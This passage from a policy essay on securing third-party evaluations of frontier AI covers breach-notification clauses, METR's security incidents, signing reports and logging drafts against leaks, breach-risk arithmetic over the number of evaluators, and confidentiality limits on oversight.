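The EU's deadlines for reporting incidents to CERT-EU don't cover warnings to developers, so a developer needs a deadline in its contract with each third party. Hurel and colleagues recommend such clauses but don't specify a number of hours. A contract could require a phone call within 24 hours of a suspected breach and a list of affected keys and files within 72. The 24 hours should run from suspicion because confirmation can take weeks, and a developer can cancel a key in minutes. The call should go to a number both sides recorded in advance. The contract should also require the developer to give the evaluator the same warning, because the developer may hold the evaluator's test questions.

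When METR discovered the stolen key in March, it alerted the AI company involved. In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to gain access to frontier models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, sent phishing messages to staff and used AI agents to search for weaknesses. METR switched off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. A developer that wants an evaluation before releasing a model should decide in advance whether to postpone the release if the evaluator has to shut down like this.

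METR had briefly taken the flawed search page offline too, but restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. A contract could also require a security test before sensitive access resumes. The warning about the hackers and the report of the flaw both came from outside METR, so third parties also need a public address for such reports and someone who reads them promptly.

### Preparing test results for a leak

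A leaker could present an evaluator's abandoned draft as proof that the evaluator had hidden a danger. Checking a leaked document against the original is much faster if the evaluator has kept the right records.

The evaluator can digitally sign each final report, much as mail servers sign messages with DKIM. If a leaker changes a score, the signature will no longer verify. The evaluator has to publish the public key beforehand and keep the private key offline, because anyone who stole it could sign forgeries.

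For drafts, a private log is better than a signature. If the evaluator signed drafts, a leaker could prove that an embarrassing one was genuine without mentioning that a later one had corrected it. For each draft, the log records the date, the file's fingerprint, the recipients, and what changed and why. The evaluator can then confirm that a leaked draft is genuine and explain the correction in the same statement. A reason written down at the time is also more convincing than one offered after the leak. To show that nobody has rewritten the log, the evaluator can deposit a fingerprint of it with an outside body every week.

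When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it released two versions of its review, dated 11 February and 3 March, and described the differences in an appendix. Anyone who later came across only the February version could find out what had changed. In another review, METR tried to mark where its conclusions drew on non-public evidence. Such marks would also help a reporter who received leaked files see which published conclusions the files might support or contradict.

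The evaluator and the developer also have to agree on who may confirm that a document is authentic. A simple rule is that each confirms only what it wrote, through one named person and a deputy. The evaluator then doesn't need the developer's permission to say that someone has altered its report. A developer with a veto could leave a forgery uncorrected because the forged scores made its model look safer.

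Staff need a standard answer to give until that person decides. METR's confidentiality policy warns that even denying access to something gives information away, because listeners can work out the rest by elimination. Similarly, if an evaluator immediately denied every forged document but refused to comment on genuine leaks, reporters would soon take "no comment" as confirmation. Staff should therefore give the same first answer about any document, which is that the evaluator is examining it and will respond by a stated time.

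METR trains new staff with live mock questioning about sensitive subjects and keeps a log of slips and near-misses. An evaluator could add a two-hour leak exercise. The organiser takes an old draft, changes one score, adds a false title and removes the message that explained a correction, then sends the result to the press officer. The team has to find the original, identify all three changes, reach the developer by phone and agree on a first statement. An observer times each step. The exercise may well fail for a simple reason, such as the only person who can open the archive being on holiday, but the evaluator can then fix the problem before a real leak.

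### Would fewer outsiders be safer?

A developer could also reduce its risk by sharing with fewer organisations. The following example is illustrative, and its figures are invented. It uses the formula already applied to Anthropic's partners in the Mythos case, here for *n* third parties that each have the same yearly chance *p* of a breach, independently of the others:

chance of at least one breach in a year = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

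| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|---|
| 40 third parties, 2% each | 1 − 0.98⁴⁰ | 55% |
| 40 third parties, 1% each | 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ | 33% |
| 10 third parties, 2% each | 1 − 0.98¹⁰ | 18% |

Cutting the number from 40 to 10 reduces the overall risk of a breach more than halving the chance at each of the 40. To reduce the overall risk to 18 per cent while keeping all 40, the developer would have to cut each one's chance to about 0.5 per cent, a quarter of the original figure.

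Breaches at different organizations are not independent when those organizations share a supplier such as LiteLLM. In August 2025, Google reported that thieves had stolen login tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. Hurel and colleagues cite the case as an example of how one trusted supplier can expose many customers' data.

Suppose that all 40 third parties use one supplier with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a breach that exposes every customer, and that each also has a separate 1 per cent chance of a breach. Each still faces a total risk of about 2 per cent. The chance of at least one breach in a year falls from 55 per cent to 1 − 0.99⁴¹, or 34 per cent, but once in a hundred years, on average, all 40 suffer a breach together, which would practically never happen if their risks were independent. Dropping 30 of the third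 parties would leave the supplier's 1 per cent risk unchanged, although fewer organisations would be affected.

The count also leaves out how much each organisation holds. Suppose a breach at any of 39 third parties would cause the developer 1 unit of harm, and a breach at the other, which has a copy of the weights, would cause 100. If each has a 2 per cent chance of a breach per year, the expected harm is 0.02 × 139, or 2.78 units a year. Dropping 30 of those 39 lowers it to 2.18. Keeping all 40 but moving the weights into a shared environment, so that a breach at the last organisation causes only 10 units of harm, lowers it to 0.98. A developer that counted only breaches would drop the 30 organisations, even though this reduces expected harm by less.

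Small evaluators also struggle to match a large company's security, which is another reason to use fewer evaluators. After its two incidents, METR hired a security lead and was planning to hire a full-time security engineer. State hackers would probably be more patient than whoever stole METR's key.

But outsiders also find faults that a developer has missed or would prefer not to discuss. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's case about the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought the company's survey of how its models were used provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. A developer that excluded METR for security reasons would have avoided this criticism. Even the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, writes that outside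 assessments can add independence and expertise.

The best response to the security worry is therefore to reduce the number of copies before reducing the number of evaluators. RUSI's summary of *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* likewise recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation. Evaluators, who benefit from wider access, took part in the workshops behind the paper, but Google, which has its own models to protect, also supported the project. Relying on a single evaluator would reduce the number of copies further, but if every developer used the same one, it would hold many competitors' secrets, as EMA did. There would also be no other evaluator to challenge its mistakes.

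Secrecy can weaken oversight even when outsiders have access. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they worried that trade secrets would leak. But to judge a risk, an evaluator may need the information a company most wants to protect. Confidentiality rules can also discourage staff from speaking to evaluators. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its policies on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and the public evidence doesn't settle who is right.

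Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators instead of publishing it, and the evaluators publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. This is a good arrangement if the evaluators can also tell the public what they were not allowed to see. METR has proposed that developers permit private interviews with staff and that assessments disclose redactions and limits on access. A developer could also give employees an approved, secure channel to its evaluators, so that they can raise concerns without sending confidential files from a personal phone.
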